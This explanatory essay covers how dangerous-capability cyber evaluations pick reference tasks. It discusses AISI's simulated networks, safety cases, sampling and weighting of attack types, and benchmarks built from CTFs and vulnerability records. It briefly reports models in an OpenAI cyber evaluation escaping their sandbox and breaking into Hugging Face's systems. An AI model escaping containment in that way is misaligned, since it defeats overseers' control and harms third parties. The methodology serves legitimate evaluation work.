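# How Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Choose Their Reference Tasks: Typical, Representative and Extreme Cases

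## What a reference task is and what it stands for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and specialist firms run these evaluations, often shortly before a new model's release, and use the results to judge how risky the release would be. Because they cannot test the model on every attack that worries them, they pick a few dozen or a few hundred test items, sometimes only one or two, and draw a conclusion about a far larger range of real activity. A reference task is a test item whose result serves as evidence about a wider class of real activities.

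The Last Ones is a well-documented example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built it as a simulated company network. A model attacking the network must complete 32 steps, from scouting it to taking it over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires the model to steal credentials, move from machine to machine and do some reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

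Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model is at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once it has access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. Even this cautious conclusion generalizes from one artificial network to many real ones.

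### From the task to the claim

The reasoning behind such a conclusion has six parts. The right-hand column arranges AISI's published description under these headings, which AISI itself does not use.

| Part | Meaning | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All the real activities about which the evaluation should support a claim | Attacks on small, weakly defended company networks by someone who already has access |
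| Threat model | Who attacks what, by which steps and with what harm | An attacker directs an AI agent, gives it network access and has it steal internal data |
| Reference case | The real or imagined attack, target or incident that the task stands for | An imagined company with a protected database |
| Reference task | The test item itself | The 32-step simulated network |
| Score | What the evaluator records | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
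| Claim about risk | What the evaluator concludes | The model can at least attack networks of this kind unaided |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out much of this chain for the opposite conclusion, that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. This one starts with the objective of no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into threat models, each made up of an actor, a means of harm and a target. In one, an AI model raises a person with technical skills but no security training to the level of a security apprentice, and that person uses it to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators then test the model on proxy tasks, chosen because they are feasible to run and performance on them should correlate with the real ability. For many of the steps, the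 paper lists "defeaters", reasons why the claim might be false despite the evidence.

The target population can be a problem because nobody has a complete list of it. Goemans and colleagues point out that states keep some attack methods secret. Companies see only part of the rest. In *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), for example, Anthropic compared 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity with a standard catalogue of attack methods. This is a useful sample of real misuse, but it includes only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its own models. Kinds of attack that nobody has yet carried out are even harder to list. Goemans and colleagues do not try to write tasks for them and rely instead on monitoring after release.

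A threat model can fail by leaving out what holds attackers back. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome, the actor and their existing resources, the bottleneck that the AI model removes, and the obstacles that remain. Goemans and colleagues would test at least the easiest threat models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. That reasoning is sound if AI skills develop in the same order as human skills, but they may not. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes a "jagged frontier" on which AI agents are better at some branches of hacking and worse at others.

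Evaluators simplify the reference case when they turn it into a task, and they may leave out the hard part. The Last Ones, for example, left out the defenders. A developer under commercial pressure could also choose tasks on which its model does badly. Goemans and colleagues list this among their defeaters and suggest that outsiders review the selection.

Scores depend on how hard the evaluator tries. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic set several models against ten simulated networks, and the models failed almost completely. When the researchers added a toolkit that turned the models' plans into working commands, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. Money matters too. In AISI's earlier paper on its simulated networks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to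 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved results by up to 59%. The unit of scoring makes a difference as well. The best run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 hours out of 14, or 43%. (AISI's later post on Mythos Preview puts the full attack at 20 hours.)

A success on a reference task is easier to interpret than a failure. A success shows that the model can do at least what the task requires. To infer from a failure that the model is harmless, an evaluator has to assume that the real attack is no easier than the task and that the model failed because it lacks the skill being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control equipment. But it got stuck on the sections involving ordinary office computers,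 so AISI did not treat the result as proof that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Every link may be sound by itself and the chain may still break. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, writes this as

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

where $\text{Warr}(C)$ means that the evidence for an inference $C$ is good enough for its declared use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the inference that runs $C_1$ first and then $C_2$. For the two to join, the end of one has to match the start of the other in the system studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or somebody has to supply separate evidence for the difference. Suppose that one study shows a model taking over an undefended simulated network, and another shows how often human intruders in company networks get away with data. Both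 concern "network attacks". Together they do not give the rate at which the model would get away with data, because the second study watched people, and watched them on networks with defenders. The familiar rule that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, which Reynolds takes from the testing theorist Michael Kane, applies only once there is a chain.

### Kinds of cyber test

Evaluators of cyber-offence use five main kinds of test. The simplest is a set of knowledge questions that the model answers in writing. These were common in 2023, but they measure what models know rather than what they can do. For this reason, Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a classification of hacking skills by a firm that tests models for them, covers only practical skills.

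A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security puzzle in which the player has to recover a hidden string of text, the flag, usually from a vulnerable server. A program can grade the answer by checking whether the string matches. According to AISI, even expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation.

When the task is to reproduce a known vulnerability, the evaluator gives the model software with a documented flaw and asks it to produce a working attack. Security professionals call a publicly known flaw a "1-day" and one that the software's maker does not yet know about a "0-day".

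The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. The model has to find its way through several machines and use information from one to attack another.

Finally, evaluators can have a model search real software for unreported flaws, or test a live system with its owner's consent. AISI has said it will track how both kinds of AI-driven campaign perform.

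### The stages of an attack

Evaluators need a common vocabulary to compare tasks with real attacks, and most take it from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from observed attacks. Its two main categories are tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the "why" of an action, the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique as the "how". Stealing passwords is a tactic, which MITRE calls credential access, and copying them from a computer's memory is one technique for doing it. Many techniques have narrower variants, called sub-techniques.

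The tactics for company networks roughly follow the course of an intrusion, though real attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance) and sets up servers, accounts and tools (resource development). The attacker then gets into the network (initial access), runs malicious code (execution), maintains access (persistence) and gains higher permissions (privilege escalation). The next steps are to hide, disable defences, steal credentials, map the network (discovery) and spread to other machines (lateral movement). The remaining tactics are collecting data, communicating with the compromised machines (command and control), carrying the data out (exfiltration), and damaging or disrupting systems (impact).

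There are now 15 tactics, but older papers list 14 because MITRE didn't split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment until April 2026. The list makes it easy to see which part of an attack a task leaves out. For example, Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker already had initial access, since there are many ways to get it.

A hardened target is a system with strong, current defences, but writers differ on how strong. For AISI, hardened and defended ranges include ones with active monitoring, detection software on each machine and staff who respond during the attack. Irregular uses the term more loosely, for targets that have little public information about them, or that would withstand an attacker without a rare advantage such as a software maker's internal documents. A claim that a model can or cannot defeat "hardened targets" therefore means little unless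 the evaluator lists the defences.

### Why a few tasks stand for many attacks

The plainest reason is the number of possible attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition of ATT&CK lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, along with 178 known attacker groups. An attack strings techniques together, and 227 techniques give about 600 billion ordered sequences of five. Most of those would make no sense as attacks, but even a tiny fraction would be more than anyone could build as test tasks. One test of a technique also doesn't show how well a model would use it in every setting. Irregular distinguishes a capability from the domain in which someone applies it, and notes that reconnaissance before a break-in is entirely different work from reconnaissance after one.

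Each task also takes a lot of work to build. A CTF needs a handful of software containers (lightweight packages that each run one program in isolation). A range, as Ghanem describes it, needs firewalls between its parts, several operating systems, realistic defensive software and a way to measure whether the attack had its intended effect. Somebody has to design it as a whole, so that a document on one machine reveals something useful about another. The people who can do this are mostly busy defending real networks, and Ghanem thinks that is probably the right use of their time.

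Running the task also costs money. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens each, can use up to a billion tokens for one model on one task. AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release. Safety also limits how realistic a task can be. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce sensitive real systems and, after such containment failures, should not.

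### Typical, representative, extreme

Because the set has to be small, its make-up matters, and four terms help describe it. A typical task is close to the most common kind in the target population. An extreme task is one the evaluator chose because it is unusually hard, rare or harmful. Coverage is the share of relevant categories with at least one task in the set. A representative set has the same mix as the target population on stated features, with stated weights.

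An invented example shows how far coverage and representativeness can come apart. Say that 70% of attacks on small firms begin with a stolen password, 20% with a known flaw that the firm has not repaired and 10% with a flaw that nobody knew about. An evaluator writes ten tasks, one with a stolen password, one with a known flaw and eight with unknown flaws. Coverage is complete, three categories out of three. A model then succeeds in 90% of its attempts at the password task, 60% at the known flaw and 10% at the unknown ones. Its plain average over the ten tasks is 23%. If the evaluator weights each category's success rate $p_c$ by its share of real attacks $w_c$, the result is

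$$\sum_c w_c\,p_c = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.76$$

or 76%. The model and the tasks are the same in both calculations. Here the password task is typical and the eight tasks with unknown flaws are extreme. Even the weighted figure matches real attacks on one feature only, the way in. If all ten tasks ran on Linux machines while the firms mostly used Windows, the set would be unrepresentative in that respect, and the 76% might be badly off.

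Few sources use "representative" this strictly. When Ghanem calls ranges "very representative", he means that they are realistic, in that they look and behave like the systems that worry him. Goemans and colleagues write of a task suite that is representative of real-world scenarios, but their argument needs the suite to be predictive, so that a model that fails it would also fail in reality. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses separate terms for these questions. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the relevant domain, while predictive and ecological validity concern whether the scores support claims about later or real-world behaviour.

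Commercial writing is even looser. SpecterOps (2026), a security company that sells ranges for testing AI, advertises that every scenario "represents proven attack paths from actual engagements" and calls the collection its "greatest hits". Those attacks worked on real clients, but a collection of greatest hits is made up of attacks experts picked because they succeeded, so it cannot show how common such attacks are or how often they fail.

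## Typical, representative and extreme tasks

People used "representative" loosely long before anyone tested AI models. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers about the term in 1979 and 1980, and identified six meanings in the early ones. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses this list to sort datasets, and the list applies equally well to sets of test tasks.

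Sometimes "representative" is praise with no reason given. It can mean that nothing biased the selection, for example that the evaluator did not drop tasks that were awkward to build. It can mean that the tasks have the same proportions as the population, so that if 70% of attacks begin with a stolen password, 70% of the tasks do too. It can also mean that a task is a typical or ideal example, or that the tasks cover the variety in the population, in whatever proportions. Or a writer can use the word vaguely at first and then explain exactly how they drew the sample, as Kruskal and Mosteller recommended.

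Strictly, a representative set is a miniature of its population, but most machine-learning researchers seem to mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. Coverage came up in 61% of them and the miniature in 14% (a paper could use both), while 9% claimed to be representative without justifying it. Calling a test set "representative" therefore doesn't guarantee that its average score applies to the average attack.

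Coverage and likeness can conflict. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict Californians' incomes from samples of about 31,000 people. A model trained on a miniature sample predicted almost as well as one trained on the full data, which was five times larger (mean squared errors of 0.7915 and 0.7912). When they instead favoured people from sparse regions of the data, the error rose to 0.8321. But a measure of disparity between the predictions for White people and for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data, fell by about a third. These numbers don't apply to evaluators, who use their tasks to test models rather than train them, but evaluators face the same trade-off because every place given to a rare kind of attack leaves one fewer for a common kind.

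Statisticians argued for decades about how to choose a sample that is a miniature of the population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes one early approach, purposive selection, in which the statistician picks units that match the population on known features and relies on correlation for the rest. For example, to estimate the average length of people's right arms when you know only the lengths of their left arms, you could pick people with average left arms, because a person's two arms are so similar. The features of attacks are less closely correlated, so a task set that matches real attacks in how the attacker gets in may still misrepresent the defences.

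Jerzy Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) did much to establish random selection instead. Chasalow and Levy read Neyman as also applying the word "representative" to the method rather than the sample. A method can then be representative even if it produces a lopsided sample, as long as the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and corrects for it.

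No sample can match a population on every characteristic. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard needed 54 groups to match Californians on age, sex and race alone, and they had 31,000 people to fill them. An evaluator who sorted 40 tasks into 54 groups would leave at least 14 empty.

### Typical tasks

Typical tasks are informative about common attacks, provided the evaluator has correctly identified which attacks are common. Psychologists have found that people judge typicality in more than one way. Rosch and Mervis argued in 1975 that the most typical members of a category have the least in common with neighbouring categories and, in natural categories, the most in common with other members of their own. By this standard, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Lawrence Barsalou showed in 1985 that people also judge typicality by closeness to an ideal, especially in categories that serve a goal.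 For example, the ideal food to eat on a diet has no calories, even though hardly any foods meet that ideal.

People arguably judge how typical a dangerous cyberattack is by how closely it matches an ideal example, rather than by how common it is. Experts asked for a typical one may describe an attack that nobody noticed until it caused a power outage, even though such attacks are unusual. An evaluator who wants common attacks therefore has to count how often each kind occurs, rather than rely on what experts call typical.

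Choosing one case to stand for many can also reflect the chooser's preferences. In the 1920s Helen and Robert Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, under the name "Middletown", and many readers took the result as a portrait of America. Chasalow and Levy point out that the Lynds described the city as unusual but also as representative as possible. The Lynds had looked for a place with few black or foreign-born residents, and they left Muncie's black residents out of their results. An evaluator who builds a clean, well-organized network to stand for a typical company may be making a similar mistake, since many real networks are disorganized.

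Political scientists often study one or two countries to learn about many, so they have tried to make the choice of a typical case less subjective. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, fit a statistical model to all the cases and call a case typical if the model predicts it closely. Their example predicts how democratic a country is from its wealth, and 26 countries came within a point of the prediction. The choice still depends on the model, and if the model leaves out something important, a country can match the prediction exactly but be unusual in other ways.

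### Extreme tasks

Seawright and Gerring measure how extreme a case is by its distance from the average, in standard deviations:

$$E_i = \left|\frac{X_i - \bar{X}}{s}\right|$$

where $X_i$ is the value for case $i$, $\bar{X}$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. On their scale of democracy, which runs from −10 to +10, the mean was 2.76 and the standard deviation 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia both scored −10, which makes them the most extreme cases, at 1.84.

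The formula applies to one dimension at a time, which matters for attacks because difficulty, rarity and harm are separate dimensions. A simple attack on a hospital may do much more damage than an intrusion that takes a spy agency months. An evaluator who calls a task extreme should therefore specify the dimension.

Extreme tasks help measure the upper limit of what a model can do, but they provide little information about models that fail them. If a set contains only extreme tasks, a harmless model and one that can almost complete them both score zero. Seawright and Gerring accept extreme cases as a way to explore a subject, but only if the researcher also compares them with ordinary cases. They warn against treating an extreme case as representative.

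Seawright and Gerring also describe ways of choosing cases that evaluators could use more. A diverse set includes a case from each category, or from both ends of a scale. They think it probably has a stronger claim to be representative than any other very small sample, including a single typical case. An influential case is one that could change the overall result a great deal. "Most similar" cases differ only in the factor of interest. For example, an evaluator could run the same simulated network with and without active defenders, and attribute the difference in results to the defenders. Seawright and Gerring wrote for scholars who want to explain causes, while evaluators mostly want to know how often a model succeeds, so the advice applies only loosely to evaluations.

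### How the weights can change the ranking

Suppose there are three types of attack. Type A is common and cheap, type C is rare and very expensive, and type B falls between them. An evaluator has measured how often two models succeed at each. All the numbers are invented.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Cost of each incident | $0.1m | $1m | $50m |
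| Share of total cost | 5% | 21% | 74% |
| Model 1's success rate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model 2's success rate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Each model's score is again a weighted average of its success rates $p_c$, with weights $v_c$:

$$S = \sum_c v_c\,p_c$$

The weights sum to one. If the question is how often the model would succeed at the usual mix of attacks, $v_c$ is the type's share of incidents, $w_c$. Model 1 then scores 0.80 and Model 2 scores 0.47. If the question is about damage, each type's weight also depends on the cost of an incident, $h_c$:

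$$v_c = \frac{w_c h_c}{\sum_k w_k h_k}$$

Now Model 1 scores 0.17 and Model 2 scores 0.33, so the order reverses. If each model attempted attacks in these proportions, Model 1 would cause an average of $231,000 of damage per attempt and Model 2 would cause $447,000. Model 2 is more harmful whenever a type C attack causes more than $14m of damage.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Google DeepMind, for example, considers both prevalence and severity when it picks attacks to study. A single typical task could not have shown the reversal. The average incident here costs $1.35m, which is not the cost of any of the three types, and the most common type costs less than a tenth of that. A task set built around type A would show Model 1 as the better hacker, which is true for type A, but would leave out almost all of the damage.

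The harm-weighted score also has a weakness, because it assumes that people will use the model to attempt the three types of attack in the old proportions. Someone who knew that Model 2 succeeds at a $50m type C attack three times in ten would be unlikely to spend most of their effort on type A. If they attempted only type C, they would cause an average of $15m of damage per attempt with Model 2 and none with Model 1.

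### Two shortcuts

Because a full set of tasks is expensive, evaluators may test one task and infer the rest of a model's abilities from it. They might conclude that a model that fails the easy task is safe, or that a model that solves the hard task can do the others. Both inferences assume that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, so that a model can do every task up to some point in that order and none beyond it.

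With success rates instead of plain passes and failures, the assumption has to be stronger. Suppose that model $m$ has an ability $\theta_m$, task $t$ has a difficulty $d_t$, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

$$p_{m,t} = f(\theta_m - d_t)$$

where $f$ rises as the gap grows. If this were true, a model that did better than another on one task would never do worse than it on a different task. Models 1 and 2 in the example break the rule. They agree about the order, since both find A easiest and C hardest, but Model 1 is better at A and Model 2 is better at C. No single number for ability can describe them both.

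Under the easy-case argument, an evaluator would give each model one attempt at a type A task and clear the model as safe if it failed. This check would clear Model 1 in 10% of cases and Model 2 in 50%, so it would favor Model 2, which does nearly twice the damage.

The hard-case argument is less dangerous, because it usually errs towards caution. Model 2's success at type C might lead an evaluator to expect near-certain success at type A, but the model fails at type A half the time. People go wrong when they reverse the argument and conclude that a model that fails the hard case can't do the rest. Model 1 never succeeds at type C but succeeds at type A nine times out of ten.

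Real models seem to be uneven in this way, which Ghanem describes as a "jagged frontier". Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones but got stuck among the ordinary office computers of Cooling Tower, which should not have been the hard part by human standards.

I would not be right to throw out the easy-case argument altogether, though.

Failure on an easy task implies failure on a harder attack when the task is a necessary step in that attack. For example, a model that cannot run a command on a remote machine, even with good tools and plenty of attempts, cannot take over a network of such machines by itself. This inference depends on how the attack works and doesn't assume a shared order of difficulty. It applies only to attacks that the model carries out alone, because a human partner could do the missing step.

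### Sampling rare attacks

Random selection seems like the fair way to choose tasks, but small random samples are unreliable. If an evaluator draws $n$ tasks at random, the chance of missing a type that makes up a share $w$ of incidents is $(1-w)^n$. For type C and 40 tasks, this is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

or about 45%. When the draw misses type C, the evaluator can compute a harm-weighted score only from A and B, which gives 0.66 for Model 1 and 0.42 for Model 2. The wrong model looks more harmful, and nothing in the results reveals the mistake. It would take 149 tasks to bring the chance of missing type C below 5%.

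*Statistics and language*, a chapter of course notes, distinguishes a representative process from a representative sample. The draw of 40 tasks is a fair process, but it still misses three-quarters of the damage almost half the time. Seawright and Gerring make a similar point by simulation. They drew 500 random samples of a variable that ranged from 0 to 1, with a true mean of 0.5. The sample means had a standard deviation of 0.009 with 1,000 cases per sample and 0.128 with five. They conclude that researchers with very few cases should choose them deliberately. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, however, compared nine methods by simulation and found that simple random sampling was generally among the best for estimating causal effects, along with selecting diverse or influential cases.

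In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the population into groups, called strata, decides how many tasks to take from each, and draws at random within each one. If the evaluator allocates 40 tasks in proportion to the population, 28 are of type A, 11 of type B and 1 of type C. The rare type is certain to appear, but one task provides very little evidence about it.

The remedy is to oversample the rare type, taking more tasks from it than its share would justify, and then to correct for this in the score. Survey researchers do this routinely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a study of suicide attempts in the United States that used a survey with extra black, Hispanic and young adult respondents and weighted the answers to match the population.

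If the evaluator takes 14 tasks of type A and 13 each of types B and C, the plain averages would be about 0.51 for Model 1 and 0.40 for Model 2. These averages don't reflect any real mix of attacks, so the evaluator calculates the success rate within each type, then applies the weights. For the frequency-weighted score, each type A task counts for 0.7/14, or 0.05, and each type C task for 0.02/13, or about 0.0015. On average, this gives the correct scores of 0.80 for Model 1 and 0.47 for Model 2. Applying the harm weights to the same success rates gives the harm-weighted scores.

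The gain is in precision. If the tasks are independent and the model attempts each one once, the standard error of a weighted score (the typical size of its sampling error) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_c \frac{v_c^2\,p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of tasks of type $c$. With the proportional split of 28, 11 and 1, Model 2's harm-weighted score of 0.33 has a standard error of 0.34, so the estimate is worthless. With 14, 13 and 13, the error falls to 0.10. The frequency-weighted score becomes slightly less precise, with an error of 0.10 instead of 0.08, which is a small price. Tasks that resemble each other would make all these errors larger.

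An evaluator who cared only about damage could use Neyman allocation, the most precise split, which makes $n_c$ proportional to $v_c\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$. For Model 2 this means about 2 tasks of type A, 9 of type B and 29 of type C, with an error of 0.07. But the evaluator would need a good guess at the success rates before the test, and would learn almost nothing about the most common attack from only two tasks.

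Random selection within each type also matters. According to the encyclopedia article *Sample Surveys*, proper sampling provides a margin of uncertainty along with the estimate. An evaluator who writes 13 type C tasks by hand, as most have to, can put them into the formula, but the result will not include the error that arises if those tasks don't represent type C.

### When nobody knows the weights

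Reweighting works only if the weights are roughly right, and for cyberattacks they may not be. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that it is hard even to construct meaningful strata when the population's distribution is unknown. Seawright and Gerring say their methods cannot be used if little or nothing is known about the population.

In the example, the ranking by harm depends on how rare type C is. If its true share of incidents were below about 0.6% instead of 2%, and A and B kept the same proportion to each other, Model 1 would be the more harmful. Telling 0.6% from 2% takes a lot of data. Even at 2%, a record of 150 incidents has about a 5% chance of containing no type C attacks. Real records are also not random samples of attacks, because victims conceal some incidents and never discover others.

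Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. Chasalow and Levy stress that data are always historical. The 2% comes from a time when attackers did not have Model 2, and type C may have been rare because so few people could carry it out.

An evaluator in this position can still publish the success rate for each type and let readers apply their own weights. Whatever the weights, Model 1's score must lie between 0 and 0.9 and Model 2's between 0.3 and 0.5. If one model did better on every type, it would rank higher under any weights. When each model does better on some types, as here, the evaluator can at least report the point at which the ranking changes, such as the $14m cost or the 0.6% share, and ask experts which side of it they believe the true value lies on. None of this helps with a type of attack for which the set has no tasks, because there is no success rate to weight.

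## Tasks taken from hacking competitions and vulnerability records

The kinds of attack in a task set depend largely on where its tasks came from. New tasks take a lot of work to build, so many evaluators start from existing material. Hacking competitions leave behind hundreds of puzzles with known answers, and governments, companies and software projects keep public records of security flaws. Four teams have described in detail how they turned such material into public benchmarks (standard test sets).

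### From archive to task set

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks of widely varying difficulty from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The team chose these competitions after scoring candidates on how many of the challenges still worked, how easy they were to run and how good the published solutions were.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) chose the flaws for *CVE-Bench* from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of known flaws. Each flaw on the list has a CVE number, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. They used only flaws published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 with a "critical" severity rating, at least 9 out of 10. Each flaw had to be in a free and open-source web application (anyone can read and copy its code) and not depend on one platform, such as Windows. They also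 dropped every flaw they could not reproduce.

The largest of the four sets comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs into open-source programs to see what makes them crash, a method called fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz has found over 13,000 flaws. For each one, it stores the input that caused the crash and checks whether the developers have fixed it. For *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) searched each project's changes for the one that stopped the crash. They dropped a flaw if the developers' note on the repair had too little detail or covered several repairs, if the crash could not be repeated, or if the flaw duplicated another. They used GPT-4.1, an AI model, to judge the notes and rewrite the good ones as task descriptions. They then checked 150 of the flaws it had kept and found that six lacked the necessary information.

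The last set of tasks came from bug bounty programmes, in which organizations pay outsiders for reporting flaws. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) looked for open-source projects with public reports that the organization had confirmed and paid for. They set up each system by hand and wrote a working attack for each flaw, and a repair if none existed.

Every task also needs an automated check for success. CVE-Bench accepts only eight outcomes, such as taking the website down, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. CyberGym uses sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it misuses its memory. An attempt succeeds if its input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. BountyBench has a similar check for discovery: the attack must work on the current version and fail once the researchers have repaired a known flaw. A model therefore gets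 no credit for discovering a flaw the researchers don't know about, unless its attack does something obvious such as making the server unavailable.

| | Cybench | CVE-Bench | CyberGym | BountyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Four hacking competitions | National Vulnerability Database | OSS-Fuzz | Public bug bounty reports |
| Dates | 2022–24 | Six weeks of 2024 | 2017 to April 2025 | 85% from 2024–25 |
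| Successful attack | Recovers the flag | Achieves one of eight outcomes | Crashes only the unrepaired version | Works only on the unrepaired version |
| Final set | 40 puzzles | 40 critical flaws | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | 40 flaws in 25 systems |

The sets differ in size mostly because of the labour needed to build them. Each CVE-Bench flaw took 5 to 24 hours of work, and a BountyBench task could take tens of hours. CyberGym is much larger because software did most of the construction. This was possible only for flaws that a sanitizer can detect, so CyberGym covers the narrowest range of flaws.

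### What each source over-represents

Every competition puzzle is designed to be solved, usually within a few days. Zhang, Perry and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles involve little code, often tens to hundreds of lines in a few files, and that their flaws are deliberate, while real flaws are usually accidental. The mix of subjects also reflects the habits of competition organizers. Sixteen of the 40 Cybench tasks are about cryptography and only two are about exploitation, which means taking control of a program or system. A model would score 40% by solving all the cryptography tasks and nothing else, compared with 5% for solving only the exploitation tasks.

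The other three sets consist of real flaws, but only in open-source software. This choice is practical because researchers can legally copy the software and run it on their own machines, but it excludes the commercial products and custom-built systems that many organizations depend on. CVE-Bench also leaves out Windows-only flaws, although many company networks run on Windows. Twelve of its 40 flaws are in content-management software such as WordPress.

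Which flaws enter these archives also depends on how people search for them. OSS-Fuzz finds flaws that random inputs can trigger. Bounty hunters search where rewards are offered, and those in BountyBench range from $10 to $30,485. The archives leave out flaws that nobody has found, or that a spy agency found and kept secret. These missing flaws are probably harder to find than the published ones, and if so, a model will succeed more often on the archived flaws than on the missing ones.

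The automatic check also limits CyberGym to flaws that a sanitizer can detect. For example, Lunary, one of the systems in BountyBench, let any user delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. This flaw caused no crash or misuse of memory, so it could not appear in CyberGym. About half of CyberGym's tasks involve one of two errors, reading past the end of a block of memory or using memory before anything has been stored in it. Success in CyberGym requires only a crash. Turning a crash into control of the machine takes further skill, which Wang and colleagues leave for future work.

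Wang and colleagues defend their narrow scope by noting that memory errors make up over 70% of high-severity flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. That is a good reason to test for them, but these companies make browsers and operating systems, and the figure may be much lower for web applications. Ten projects supply over a third of the tasks, but the paper's conclusions held when the tasks were resampled to balance the projects and crash types. The set also contains no logic errors, which resampling can't correct.

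All four share a bias, because every task contains a flaw and the model is usually told to find or exploit one. A real attacker may be searching for a flaw that isn't there, and has to decide whether a program is worth another week of searching. These scores don't measure how well a model makes that decision.

### Discovery and recall

Competition players often publish their solutions, and software projects publish their fixes. AI developers train their models on much of the public internet, so a model may have seen the answer to a task before an evaluator sets it. The evaluation then measures what the model remembers, which may be quite different from what it could have worked out. Cybench favoured competitions with detailed published solutions because the solutions helped verify that each task worked, but they are also available as training data.

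The best way to detect recall is to compare tasks from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Zhang, Perry and colleagues mention a case from another benchmark, built from a student competition at New York University. A Claude 3 model beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its cutoff. Such a large drop is hard to explain by difficulty alone, though the 2023 finals may have been harder.

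Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on CyberGym and found no clear effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved 11.9% of the older tasks and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, a drop of about two-fifths, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance because there were only 142 newer tasks, of which the model solved eight. A fairly large effect could therefore have gone unnoticed. CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025, so the comparison cannot be run on models with a later cutoff.

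Even partial recall can matter. A model that remembers only the description of a flaw has a much easier task than one that has to find it, and BountyBench gives an idea of how much easier. One agent (a model with software that lets it run commands) built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 5% of the discovery tasks. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues gave it the full bug report and asked it to exploit the same flaws, it succeeded in 67.5%. A model that had memorized the reports could therefore look very good at discovering flaws when it could only exploit flaws that had been described to it.

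A model that remembers a thousand known flaws could still be a real help to attackers, many of whom use such flaws against organizations that haven't repaired them. But the result isn't evidence that the model can find new flaws.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by using recent tasks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues report that the agents' successful discoveries were worth $9,700 in bounties, of which $7,920 was for flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff, so public reports can't explain most of that total. But tasks age, so evaluators have to keep replacing them. ARVO, the archive that supplied 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws, does not regularly add new ones. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a later benchmark, therefore uses its own software to build tasks directly from OSS-Fuzz.

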